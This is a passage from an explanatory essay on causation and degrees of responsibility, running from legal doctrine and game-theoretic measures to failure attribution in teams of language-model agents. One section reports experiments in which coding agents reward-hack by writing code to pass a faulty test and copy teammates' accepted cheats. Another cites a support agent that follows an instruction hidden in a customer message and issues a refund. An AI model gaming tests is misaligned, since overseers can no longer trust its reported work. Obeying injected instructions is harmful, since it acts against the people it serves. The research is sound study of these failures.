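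Abrams suggests that a court should start from the injury and trace its causes backwards, stopping at the first person who can bear full responsibility for it. Earlier actors are still causes, but no responsibility is left for them. The search doesn't stop at the waiter, because he did nothing wrong. The legal philosopher Michael Moore has objected that the doctrine treats free choices as if they had no causes. Abrams replies that free will can't be what matters, since the waiter's choice is as free as an arsonist's.

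The doctrine can still give strange results. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man sets explosives against a prison wall to free some inmates, knowing that the blast will kill a guard. The fuse goes out, and a passing stranger relights it to enjoy the explosion. Under standard doctrine, the man did not legally cause the guard's death, even though his explosives killed the guard.

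A strict rule would also make some duties pointless. Because thieves steal cars, drivers shouldn't leave their keys in the ignition, but that duty would mean little if every theft released the driver from liability. The second Restatement therefore makes an exception. As Open Casebook explains, a later crime does not release the first actor if it was a foreseeable consequence of his negligence, or if the likelihood of such a crime was what made his conduct negligent. The third Restatement drops the language of superseding causes but reaches much the same conclusions.

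Courts still disagree about how much weight foreseeability should have. In 2015 Christal McGee, driving at 107 miles per hour, hit Wentworth Maynard's car while using a Snapchat filter that displayed her speed. Maynard sued Snapchat, arguing that the filter had encouraged her to speed. The trial court dismissed the claim, reasoning in part that McGee's criminal driving had broken the causal chain. The Georgia Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the issue depended on whether a prudent manufacturer would have foreseen some such harm, which a jury or other fact-finder should decide.

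Foreseeability can't be the whole test either. Abrams notes that a driver who leaves a pedestrian unconscious in the road may be liable when a second car runs him over, even if nobody could have foreseen it. According to a treatise on vLex, criminal courts also tend to distinguish "responsive" later acts, which depend on what the defendant did, from "coincidental" ones, which don't. Bill's swerve is responsive, while the act of the stranger who happened to be passing the prison wall is coincidental.

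### The assassin and the bodyguard

Triantafyllou and colleagues looked for a definition of cause suited to agents that observe one another and act in turn. Their 2022 study predates current teams of language-model agents, but some methods researchers now use on those teams share its basic construction.

In this model, each agent has an *information state*, which contains everything its choice depends on, and a *policy*, which is a rule for choosing an act given that information. The world, the agents' observations, their information states and their acts are all variables in one structural causal model. When the analyst changes one act, each later agent uses its policy to choose again, based on what it would then know.

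Chance makes this harder because two models can fit any statistics we could collect, yet give different answers about what an agent would have done on a particular occasion if the signal had been different. Suppose an agent goes left or right with equal probability, whatever signal it sees. In one model, a hidden coin flip alone decides the direction. In another, heads means left after a green signal but right after a red one, and tails means the reverse. Triantafyllou and colleagues had to choose between such models by assumption, and they used a class that rules out the second kind.

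In their main example, a bodyguard can put an antidote in the victim's water or wine, and it works only if it is in the same drink as the poison. An assassin watches and then poisons the other drink. The bodyguard chooses the water, so the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies.

| Antidote | Poison | Victim |
|---|---|---|
| In the water, as actually happened | In the wine | Dies |
| In the wine, and the assassin responds | In the water | Dies |
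| In the wine, with the assassin's act held fixed | In the wine | Survives |

The Halpern–Pearl definition allows the calculation in the last row, so it counts putting the antidote in the water as a cause of the death. Triantafyllou and colleagues find this unacceptable, because nothing the bodyguard could have done with the antidote would have saved the victim. The assassin poisoned the wine only because the antidote was in the water.

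They exclude the bodyguard's act with a condition they call *actual cause-witness minimality*. The third clause of the Halpern–Pearl definition already bars unnecessary acts from a cause, but it doesn't cover the acts that the analyst froze. The new condition counts both the acts in the cause and the frozen acts. Blaming the bodyguard requires changing one act and freezing another. Changing the assassin's act alone saves the victim, so the condition rules out the two-act explanation.

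Their other condition, *counterfactual eligibility*, is motivated by a simpler example. An assassin has two chances to poison the victim's water. Her policy is to poison it unless it already contains poison, so she poisons it at the first chance and leaves it alone at the second. If we change only her first act, she poisons the water later and the victim still dies. The victim survives only if we also hold her second act fixed, so the "cause" of death under the but-for test includes her decision *not* to poison the water at the second chance.

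The account prevents this by requiring that an agent have the same information in the imagined course of events as it had when it acted. The assassin left the water alone because she knew it contained poison. In the imagined course of events the water has no poison in it, so her decision to leave it alone can't be part of the cause.

The resulting definition starts with a but-for cause, which may consist of several acts, and sorts the acts into two groups. Those that the agents would have chosen on the same information are the cause. The others are a *contingency*, meaning a background condition that the analyst may set. In the case of the two chances, the first poisoning is the cause and the later restraint is the contingency. In the case of the fish, Ann's weedkiller is the cause of their death and Carl's inaction is the contingency. In the road accident, Ann's braking and Bill's swerve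 each count as a cause.

Ignoring abnormal possibilities, as Halpern has proposed for other puzzles, would mean that neither the bodyguard nor the assassin caused the death. The victim survives only if the poison and the antidote end up in the same drink. An assassin who can see the antidote would be unlikely to put the poison with it, so perhaps we should ignore that outcome as abnormal. But then no possibility remains in which the victim survives, so nothing counts as a cause of the death.

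When agents act in sequence, an agent can also lower its measured responsibility by planning further attempts. On Chockler and Halpern's scale, an assassin who poisons the water at her first chance and would not have tried again has a degree of responsibility of 1. If she would have tried again, her degree drops to 1/2, because two of her acts would have to change for the victim to live. Triantafyllou and colleagues remove this reduction by not counting the extra changes to an agent's own acts when they compute its degree.

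They tested how much these corrections matter in a team version of Goofspiel, a bidding game. Each player holds cards numbered 1 to N. In each round, every player bids one card, and the team with the higher total wins a prize card. Two programmed agents played against two opponents who followed a partly random policy. For each N from 4 to 8, the researchers took 50 games that the agents had failed to win and searched for the moves that caused the failure.

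Even in simple games, the outcome had many causes. In one five-round game, every player bid the card that matched the prize in every round, and the game ended 0–0. The search found 19 combinations of changed moves and contingencies that would have given the agents a win.

With six cards, the two agents made 12 moves in total. In at least half of those games, two or more of the 12 moves counted as parts of causes under the Halpern–Pearl definition despite failing the information condition. Under the but-for test, three or more did. The largest total change in the agents' degrees of responsibility after correcting these violations ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on how the researchers calculated the degrees. Typical changes were presumably smaller.

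The experiment shows that the choice of definition matters in ordinary play, not only in philosophers' examples. It doesn't show that the new definition is right, because the researchers counted violations of conditions they proposed themselves. They also knew every agent's policy and could search all alternatives, neither of which is usually possible outside a small game.

### How one agent's cheating changes the next

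The bodyguard's defence depends on how the assassin would have responded, which is given in the example. With real agents, we have to find this out by experiment. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) does so for coding agents built on language models, in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models.

Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test contained a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions told the agent not to write code specially for the tests, and to report any task it couldn't complete as specified. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code specially to pass the faulty test.

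When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared file showing the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

That comparison has a weakness, because the cheats came from live teammates and might have clustered on problems where cheating was easy. In a later experiment, Vaid planted the records and varied only the number of accepted cheats in them. With gpt-4.1, 9% of agents cheated after a record with no cheats and 86% after a record with one. The rate rose from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna and from 17% to 58% for gpt-5.6-terra.

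By these figures, at most about 9 in every 86 of gpt-4.1's later cheats would have happened anyway. At least about 77 happened only because the agent had seen a teammate's accepted cheat, although nobody can tell which ones. If we held the later agents' conduct fixed, we would wrongly conclude that the first cheat had no effect on any of them.

The response also depended on which model saw the cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. A first cheat may therefore have large consequences in one team and none in another, and the first agent may have no way of knowing which will happen.

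The trouble sometimes began before any agent had cheated. In the live teams, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the shared file was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When agents working alone read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. In teams with an empty file and without the sentence, only 4 of 68 did. An account of what caused this cheating would therefore have to include the people who wrote the instructions and the faulty test.

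Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer that read the code approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Adding a note to the record that an audit had reversed an acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid suggests that agents may treat the "accepted" label as permission, and that they also learn from the record how to pass a test that honest code can't. The experiments with different labels support the first explanation, and the copying of rejected cheats supports the second.

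Warnings worked better when they came early. With one cheater in an unlabelled record, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That number fell to 12 after one warning from an honest teammate, and to 2 after two warnings. But if the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning. An agent that wants to prevent a joint harm may therefore have only a short time when speaking up makes much difference.

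Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours, and one planted agent in each network cheated in every round. On one problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but stayed at 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the other agents. Copying may not explain the whole gap, since agents also cheated more after watching honest teammates fail. On a second problem, the cheat didn't spread, and all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

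The effect may be weaker outside the laboratory. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents that picked up exploits from a shared message board but were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

### Tracing a failed run to one agent and one step

When a team of language-model agents fails at a task, its developers usually have a complete log and want to know which step to fix. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) turned this problem into a test called Who&When in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. According to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), the test contains 184 failed runs from two agent systems. Each run is labeled with its *decisive error*, the earliest step at which correcting the agent's action would have turned the failure into a success. This amounts to a but-for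 test that lets later agents respond to the correction and selects the earliest cause when there are several.

Researchers usually report two scores. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines agent-level accuracy as the share of runs in which a method identifies the right agent, and step-level accuracy as the share in which it identifies the exact step.

The simplest method is to give the log to a language model and ask which agent and which step were responsible. Zhang and colleagues found that a model identifies the agent more accurately when it reads the whole log at once, perhaps because identifying the agent requires comparing several agents' behaviour. It identifies the step more accurately when it reads the log one step at a time, since models have trouble finding a detail in a long text.

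In *Who Broke the System?*, Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with their own method, AgentLocate. In AgentLocate, one model proposes an agent and a step, three others re-examine the log and vote, and the researchers then train the first model on the results. The table gives some of their results for runs by automatically generated teams.

| Method | Model | Right agent | Right step |
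|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the whole log | GPT-4o | 52% | 12% |
| Judge reads step by step | GPT-4o | 29% | 19% |
| AgentLocate, whole log | GPT-4o | 62% | 31% |
| AgentLocate, whole log | Qwen2.5-7B | 69% | 38% |

The exact percentages are all multiples of 1/42, so the test set seems to have had only 42 runs, and a single run changes a score by more than two percentage points. Even the best method in the table misses the step in most runs.

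Newer models have not solved the problem. In *ReCast* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna, Qwen3.5-27B and DeepSeek V4 Flash, judging step by step, found the right step in 11% to 32% of cases on Who&When and on TraceElephant, the benchmark from *Seeing the Whole Elephant*. Long logs are especially hard. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites results on Who&When in which step-level accuracy averages around 15% for logs of 10 steps and drops to nearly zero as logs approach 100 steps.

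Xia and colleagues found that judges are biased toward blaming agents that check or retrieve information late in a run, because earlier mistakes first become visible at that point. These agents are also among the most common true sources of failure, so blaming them is often correct, which makes the bias harder to notice.

The labels are debatable too. Xia and colleagues describe a run in which a user asks how much money someone could make by collecting bottles, based on prices from Wikipedia. A "recycling expert" agent fails to retrieve the price, a "validation expert" then uses an assumed price, and the final answer is wrong. The assumed price is labeled the decisive error. But if the recycling expert could have retrieved the real price, correcting that earlier failure would presumably also have led to the right answer. Some cases in Who&When Pro, a larger successor, have more than one acceptable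 answer, according to *DeFA* (2026).

### Running the log again with one step changed

A judge that only reads the log has to infer what would have happened if something had been different. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that such a judge can't distinguish what caused a failure from what merely accompanied it. For example, poor checking is common in failed runs, but other researchers have found that it is also common in successful ones. The alternative is to restore the run to an earlier point, change something, and let the agents continue.

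*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives an example of how reading a log can lead to the wrong conclusion. A customer sends a support agent a message containing a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The step that issued the refund only carried out a decision the agent had already made, but someone reading the log could easily blame that step.

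Shah's method treats the run as a structural causal model. For each step, it keeps the earlier steps as they were, has the agent choose again, and lets the run continue from there. Because language models' outputs are partly random, it repeats this many times and compares how often the run fails.

Suppose a run has three steps, only the second matters, and it goes wrong half the time. If a run fails, redoing it from step 2 succeeds half the time. Redoing it from step 1 also succeeds half the time, even though step 1 is irrelevant, because step 2 happens again too. Redoing step 3 never helps. Shah therefore picks the *latest* step at which redoing the run makes a measurable difference, which here is step 2.

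Shah's rule is almost the reverse of the Who&When rule, which picks the earliest step whose correction would have helped. Suppose one agent invents a price, and a checker that catches half of such errors misses this one. The decisive error is the invented price under the Who&When rule but the missed check under Shah's, because redoing the check would still rescue half the runs. Both steps made a difference, so causation alone can't settle which to choose. Courts once used a similar shortcut, the "last wrongdoer" rule, but largely gave it up because it let off people whose duty was to guard against the later wrong. A developer trying to prevent the next failure may have good reason to fix both steps.

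Shah tested the method only on small artificial models in which the right answers were known in advance. It recovered those answers, but that is weak evidence of its accuracy on real logs. The method also doesn't cover tools with real side effects, such as issuing refunds, because a developer can't repeat those actions a hundred times as a test.

A replay also has to restart from the same state as the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 points in simulated runs in which tools sometimes failed at random, and restored each one five times. The five copies always behaved identically, so comparing them only with one another would not have revealed a problem. But they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 of the 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files left out the position of the random number generator. Once the researchers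 restored that as well, every copy matched the original.

These runs used a fixed policy and no language model, and the final grade never changed, so it is unclear how much such errors matter in practice. Pakhomov and Nijkamp conclude that anyone who explains a failure by replay should first measure how well an unedited replay matches the original. They found no such measurement reported for any of the replay methods they examined.

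They also distinguish changing what an agent sees from changing what happened. Suppose one agent deletes a file and writes a note saying so. Removing the note from the record while leaving the file deleted tests only the effect of the note. To test the effect of the deletion, the rerun has to start before the deletion. The first test holds fixed everything the deletion had already changed, so this is again the choice between fixed and responding conduct.

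Xia and colleagues are more sceptical of replay. They argue that changing one step alters later prompts, tool results and coordination, so the step that seems to have caused the failure can vary from one rerun to the next. This is a problem for a developer who needs a single answer, but the variation may also accurately reflect how the team behaves. If later agents respond unpredictably, an early step may have made failure more likely without making it certain, and only repeated runs can measure by how much.

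Creating failures deliberately is a more reliable way to get correct labels. Who&When Pro replays a recorded run up to some step and inserts one error, yielding 12,326 labels. The method depends on inserting only one error.

When several errors combine, correcting one step at a time can fail in the same way as the but-for test. If no single correction would make a run succeed, Wang and colleagues select the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. But if the errors combine like the three men's pushes on the car, correcting any one of them changes nothing, so the rule doesn't identify a step.

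## How much responsibility each agent bears

When several agents' errors or actions combine to cause harm, changing any one of them may not change the outcome. One agent may still have come close to deciding the outcome, or have contributed more to the harm than the others. Researchers have proposed several ways to quantify each agent's responsibility, and these give different results even in simple cases.

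Chockler and Halpern base the degree of responsibility of an act that caused the harm on k, the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the harm depended on that act. The degree is 1/(k + 1), or 0 if the act wasn't a cause. Their measure uses an early version of the Halpern–Pearl definition, under which each of the three men who pushed the car is individually a cause.

k is 5 in the 11–0 election, 0 in the 6–5 election and 1 for the three men at the car, so the degrees of responsibility are 1/6, 1 and 1/2. The UK Supreme Court gives the example of 20 people pushing a bus over a cliff. If it takes 13 people to move the bus, seven of the other 19 would have to stay back before any one person's push made a difference, so k is 7 and each person's degree is 1/8.

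As with the car, these degrees needn't add up to 1. They total 5/2 for the bus and 6 for the close election.

Preemption is more awkward. The late fire has a degree of 0. The noon fire has a degree of 1 if we may hold fixed the fact that the late fire burned nothing, since no fact then has to change. But this means imagining that the late fire reaches a standing house and leaves it unharmed. Chockler and Halpern suggest that we might rule out such unreasonable situations. We would then have to remove the late fire, which is one change, and the noon fire's degree would drop to 1/2. It is hard to see why an arsonist should be half as responsible for a house he alone burned down because someone else was on the way to burn it too.

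Chockler and Halpern acknowledge other limits, and say that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. Each of the winner's voters in a 100–99 election has a degree of responsibility of 1, the same as the only voter in a 1–0 election, even though 99 other people helped the winner in the first case.

Their measure also ignores the size of a contribution. They imagine a porch that can bear 999 pounds. One person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it, another dumps 100, and it collapses. They report a degree of 1/2 for each person and propose weighting the acts to reflect the difference. An act's degree becomes its own weight divided by the sum of that weight and the smallest total weight of other acts that would have to change for the outcome to depend on it. But the porch would have held if either load had been missing, so both degrees are 1 under their definition. They remain 1 after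 weighting, because no other act has to change. The weights work if the porch can bear only 99 pounds, so that either load is enough to collapse it. The degrees are then 0.9 and 0.1.

An agent's degree of responsibility also depends on the choice of variables. If the model of the 11–0 election has one variable for the first voter and one for the other ten combined, only one variable has to change before the first vote is decisive, so the first voter's degree rises from 1/6 to 1/2.

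In *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety*, Baier, Klatt and colleagues (2025) trace software failures to the states a program passed through. They object that the measure considers only the easiest way for an act to become decisive. Suppose a failure would not have happened if A and B had both acted differently, or if D and any two of ten other agents had. A needs one other agent to act differently and D needs two, so A's degree of responsibility is 1/2 and D's is 1/3. But only B can fill that role for A, while any of 45 pairs can fill it for D. If we consider every way of becoming decisive, D seems to matter much more.

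### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a method for dividing the gains from cooperation. In this method, the agents join one at a time in a random order, and each gets credit for whatever its arrival adds. An agent's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

To apply this to a harm, let v(J) be 1 if the acts of a group J are enough to cause the harm, and 0 if they aren't. With n agents in all, agent i's value is the sum, over every group J that leaves i out, of

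[ |J|! × (n − |J| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(J and i together) − v(J) ]

Here |J| is the number of agents in J, and an exclamation mark means the product of all whole numbers from 1 up to the number before it. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of J come before i. The second bracket is what i adds when it joins J.

Able adds nothing to the empty group, because one man can't move the car, and nothing to Baker and Charlie together, because they can already move it. He adds 1 to Baker alone and 1 to Charlie alone, and each of these groups has a weight of 1! × 1!/3! = 1/6. Able's value is therefore 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3. For the bus, the thirteenth person to join makes the difference, and each of the 20 is equally likely to be thirteenth, so each gets 1/20.

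| Case | Chockler–Halpern degree | Sum of degrees | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of 11–0, each winning voter | 1/6 | 11/6 | 1/11 |
| Vote of 6–5, each winning voter | 1 | 6 | 1/6 |
| Vote of 100–99, each winning voter | 1 | 100 | 1/100 |
| Three push a car, two needed | 1/2 | 3/2 | 1/3 |
| Twenty push a bus, 13 needed | 1/8 | 5/2 | 1/20 |

The Shapley value distinguishes the 100–99 election from the 1–0 election, in which the only voter gets 1. Halpern was already working on a definition based on it for this reason. The Shapley value also reverses the order of A and D in the software example, giving A about 0.17 and D about 0.49. But unlike Chockler and Halpern's measure, it doesn't show how close anyone came to being able to save the bus, because each person on the bus gets 1/20 whether it takes one person to move it or all 20.

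Four conditions, or axioms, determine the Shapley value:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole amount.
- Symmetry: two agents who would add the same to every group get the same share.
- Null player: an agent who never adds anything gets 0.
- Additivity: if we combine two separate problems by adding their amounts, each agent's share is the sum of its shares in the two.

Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies all four axioms, so anyone who thinks Able's share of responsibility should differ from 1/3 must reject one of them or choose a different v.

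The choice of v needs care because the formula depends on what a group's acts could have done, not on which process did the damage. For the noon fire and the late fire, v is 1 for either fire alone, so each gets 1/2 of the responsibility, although the late fire burned nothing. We therefore have to decide first which acts were causes, then divide responsibility among those acts.

### Two cars at an icy junction

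Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, extend this approach to harms that depend partly on chance. They start from a version of the NESS test in which the sufficient sets are groups of agents. They quantify this with v(J), the probability of the harm when the members of J behave as they did and everyone else does their best to prevent it.

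In the paper's example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in snow. They will crash unless at least one of them stops. When braking, car 1 has a 0.2 chance of failing to stop, and car 2 has a 0.6 chance. Both cars choose not to brake, and they crash.

| Whose actual choice we keep | What the other car does | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Both cars' | (neither brakes) | 1 |
| Car 1's only | Car 2 brakes | 0.6 |
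| Car 2's only | Car 1 brakes | 0.2 |
| Neither car's | (both brake) | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |

The cars can join in only two orders. If car 1 comes first, its failure to brake raises the chance of a crash from 0.12 to 0.6, which adds 0.48. If it comes second, it raises the chance from 0.2 to 1, which adds 0.8. The average is 0.64. Car 2 adds 0.2 − 0.12 = 0.08 if it comes first and 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 if it comes second, for an average of 0.24.

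The two shares add up to 0.88 because Mu and Najib divide only the risk that the cars could have avoided. They assign nobody the remaining 0.12, which is the chance that the cars would have crashed even if both had braked.

Car 1 bears more responsibility because by not braking it gave up a 0.8 chance of stopping, while car 2 gave up only a 0.4 chance. If p and q are the chances that car 1 and car 2 fail to stop when they brake, car 1's share is (1 − p)(1 + q)/2 and car 2's is (1 − q)(1 + p)/2. We can test the explanation by keeping p at 0.2 and changing q. If car 2 could never have stopped (q = 1), its share falls to 0 and car 1's rises to 0.8. If car 2 was certain to stop when it braked (q = 0), its share rises to 0.6 and car 1's falls to 0.4.

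These results seem right as long as the difference in ability was nobody's doing. A car that would have slid through the junction whatever it did can't be responsible for choosing not to brake. The results seem much less reasonable if car 2 grips badly because its owner neglected it. Every loss of grip then reduces car 2's share of responsibility and raises car 1's, even though car 1 had no part in the neglect.

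The remedy is to include the earlier choice in the model. Suppose car 2's owner could have fitted winter tyres that would have made stopping certain, and treat the owner and the car as one agent. That agent's best effort to prevent a crash now includes fitting the tyres. If we keep only car 1's choice, the chance of a crash falls from 0.6 to 0, and if we keep neither, it falls from 0.12 to 0. Car 2's share becomes 0.6 and car 1's becomes 0.4. The crash is the same, but the order of responsibility has reversed because the model begins earlier. Anyone who uses such a measure has to decide how far back an agent's options go.

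Mu and Najib's measure concerns the risk that a choice added, whatever happened afterwards. Suppose car 1 brakes and car 2 doesn't. The chance of a crash is 0.2, compared with 0.12 if both had braked, so car 2's share is 0.08 and car 1's is 0. If they do crash, car 2's share is still 0.08, even though it is the only one that chose badly. If both cars brake and crash anyway, both shares are 0.

The number also depends on how we describe the outcome. Mu and Najib state that an agent's responsibility can't fall when we describe an avoidable outcome more broadly, but under their formula it can. Suppose a man has a 0.9 chance of dying tonight of an illness, and someone gives him a drug that cures the illness but has a 0.9 chance of killing him. The responsibility of the person who gave him the drug is 0.9 for "he dies of the drug" but 0 for "he dies", because his chance of death is 0.9 with or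 without the drug. The illness is a backup cause, like the late fire in the earlier example.

### Is there a fixed total to divide?

The efficiency axiom assumes that a harm comes with a certain amount of responsibility to be divided among the agents. The philosopher Alex Kaiserman calls this the pie fallacy. In his view, an agent's responsibility for an outcome depends on the agent, the outcome and the relation between them, not on how responsible anyone else is.

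His argument compares two shootings. In the first, a lone assassin fires a bullet that is enough to kill, and is fully responsible for the death. In the second, another assassin's equally deadly bullet arrives at the same moment. The first assassin's gun, aim and intention are unchanged, and the bullet does what it did before. It is hard to see why the second assassin's presence would halve the first's responsibility. Michael Zimmerman, who raised the point earlier, remarked that if acting with others reduced responsibility, wrongdoers could reduce their own by getting friends to join in.

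Kaiserman accepts that an agent is less responsible when its act supplied only part of what the harm required, as when two assassins each shoot a victim so tough that it takes two bullets to kill him. Each assassin is less responsible because his contribution was partial, not because the other has taken over some of the responsibility. If the second gun had fallen off a shelf and gone off, the first assassin's contribution would have been just as partial, though nobody else would have been responsible.

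Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs (2024), in *Graded causation and moral responsibility*, develop this into two requirements for any measure of causal contribution. It must not automatically give the same value to every cause that was necessary for the harm, and it must not lower a cause's value merely because someone adds another independent cause. Their example is companies that dump chemicals into a river, where ten units are enough to wipe out a species of fish. They propose measuring how close each act came to being sufficient for the harm. The table compares this measure with the other two.

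| Units dumped | Chockler–Halpern degree | Shapley value | Closeness to being sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 9, B 1 | 1 each | 1/2 each | A much closer than B |
| A 10 | 1 | 1 | Sufficient |
| A 5, B 5 | 1 each | 1/2 each | Equally close, neither sufficient |
| A 10, B 10 | 1/2 each | 1/2 each | Both sufficient |
| A 10, B 10, C 10 | 1/3 each | 1/3 each | All sufficient |

Chockler and Halpern's measure fails both requirements. In the first row it doesn't distinguish nine units from one, and in the last two rows A's degree falls because C joined. The Shapley value has the same problems in those rows. We can fix the first row's result by treating each unit of chemicals as a separate contributor, which gives A 9/10 and B 1/10. No similar change fixes the last row, because efficiency forces the shares down whenever the number of equal contributors rises.

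The obvious objection to the second requirement is that many people feel each voter is less responsible in the 11–0 election than in a 6–5 election. Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs explain that feeling differently. When a thousand companies dump chemicals, dumping looks normal, and it is harder for any one company to behave better than all the others. That may partly excuse each company without reducing its causal contribution. They add that we use causes to predict and explain things, and we can predict and explain the death of the fish from A's ten units equally well whether or not C dumps any.

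The explanation is reasonable for pollution and voting, but it doesn't fit every case. In *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*, Bernstein imagines 100 assassins who each press a button that launches a fatal missile at the same victim. She reports that many people think the sheer number of assassins lessens each one's responsibility. But assassination does not become normal because 100 people take part in it. Either those who see less responsibility here are making the mistake that Kaiserman describes, or numbers matter in some way that he leaves out.

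A fixed total is appropriate when there is something definite to divide. If the owner's car was worth $9,000, the three men together should not pay more than that, so a rule whose shares add up to the whole is useful. But this limit on payment is no reason to think that Able did something less serious because Baker and Charlie were there. If an agent chooses its acts to reduce its penalty, and the penalty for a harm is the agent's Shapley value, it can halve the penalty by finding an equal partner for each participant, without making the victim any safer. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility creates the same incentive, since it drops from 1/8 to 1/28 when 40 people push the bus.

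### Necessary or sufficient

Measuring closeness to sufficiency removes that incentive, but it can obscure who could have prevented the harm. In the first row of the pollution table, company B dumped only one unit, yet either company could have saved the fish on its own by dumping nothing. A measure that puts B far below A does not reflect that.

In Bernstein's main example, two assassins, neither aware of the other, shoot the same man. In one version a single bullet is enough to kill him, and in the other it takes both. Each assassin is more responsible for the death in the first version if responsibility depends on how close each shot came to being enough to kill him, but more responsible in the second if it depends on whether the shot was necessary, because either assassin could then have saved the man by not firing.

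Bernstein illustrates the appeal of the second answer with a case in which five soldiers must all press their buttons to launch a weapon at a group of children. If four press and one refuses, the one who refuses has saved the children single-handedly. If refusing counts for so much, it seems that pressing the button should count for a great deal too.

Chockler and Halpern's degree is 1/2 for each assassin when one bullet is enough and 1 when it takes two, so it supports the second answer. The Shapley value is 1/2 in both versions, but only because it always gives two interchangeable agents half each. Bernstein argues that "how much an agent caused" has two meanings here, each with something in its favour, and she doesn't choose between them. On either meaning, each assassin's responsibility depends on how tough the victim is, which neither assassin controls.

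Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs base degrees of responsibility on sufficiency, and explain the appeal of necessity by treating it as all or nothing. They add a third assassin to the case in which one bullet is enough to kill. Each shot is now further from being necessary, since two others would have to hold their fire before it mattered, but the assassins don't seem any less responsible. It may matter morally whether an agent could have prevented the death alone, but if the agent couldn't, they argue, it makes no difference how many others would have had to help.

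This is a persuasive objection to 1/(k + 1), because its values below 1 differ only in this way. It also suggests replacing the single number with two facts about each agent, namely what share the agent supplied of what the harm required and whether the agent could have prevented the harm alone. For example, Company B supplied a tenth of what the harm required and could have prevented it, while Able supplied half the force needed to move the car but could not have prevented the loss.

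### Whether causation has degrees at all

All these proposals are attempts to measure how much each act contributed. In *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) argue that philosophers should give up the idea that one cause of an event can be more of a cause than another.

Part of the evidence for degrees of causation comes from psychology. When experimenters ask people how far they agree that one thing caused another, many choose an answer in the middle of the scale. But Kevin O'Neill and colleagues found that people were less confident in their middling answers than in their extreme ones. People who chose the middle may have been unsure whether one thing caused the other at all.

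A stronger argument is that we need degrees of causation to make sense of degrees of responsibility. Sartorio imagines three people who each tip ten litres of poison into a lake. All of the first person's poison reaches the water, all of the second's evaporates, and only a drop of the third's gets through. The first person seems more culpable than the third, and the difference appears to lie in how much each caused. Baron and colleagues reply that the first person caused *more pollution*. We can describe that difference in the amount of the effect without saying that anyone was more of a cause.

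The reply doesn't work for a death, because a person can't cause 60% of a death. A more general answer, called "cutting out the middleman", covers such cases. If someone says that X is more responsible than Y because X was more of a cause, some other fact will explain why X was more of a cause. For example, X's act may have come closer to being sufficient for the death, or the death may have been less likely without it. That fact can explain the difference in responsibility directly.

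Too many facts could also serve as the measure of how much an act contributed. Different philosophers have based degrees of causation on necessity, sufficiency, closeness in time, the energy that passes from cause to effect, and the number of sufficient sets an act belongs to. Baron and colleagues use their own paper as an example. One author might supply the idea without which there would be no paper, another might put in the most hours, and a third might write most of the words. Each of these facts matters for some purpose, such as deciding whom to thank or who should do the revisions, but none is the real measure of contribution.

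Baron and colleagues think these rankings can't be combined into an overall one, and appeal to a theorem about voting that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved. Suppose the order of the three authors is A, B, C for ideas; B, C, A for hours; and C, A, B for words. A is ahead of B on two of the three lists, B is ahead of C on two, and C is ahead of A on two, so ranking them by majority produces a circle. Arrow showed that *every* method of combining rankings breaks at least one of four reasonable-looking conditions. The method must work for any set of rankings, put X above Y if every list does, order X and Y regardless of where any third item stands, and not let a single list always decide the result.

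This argument is weaker than it looks because Arrow's theorem applies only when all we have are rankings. If we know how many hours and words each author contributed, we can give each kind of contribution a weight and add them up, and a weighted sum satisfies all four conditions as Baron and colleagues state them. But we still have to choose the weights. Facts about causation don't determine how many hours of work equal one good idea, and the right weights for deciding whom to thank may be wrong for deciding who does the revisions. This problem casts doubt on a single all-purpose degree of causation, even without Arrow's theorem.

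If they are right, the numbers in this section are still useful, but a common interpretation of them is wrong. Chockler and Halpern's degree still measures how far an act was from being decisive, and Mu and Najib's shares still divide an avoidable risk. But neither estimates an underlying quantity of causation that a better method might measure more accurately. To choose between them, we have to decide what we want to use the number for.

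### When only the group is responsible

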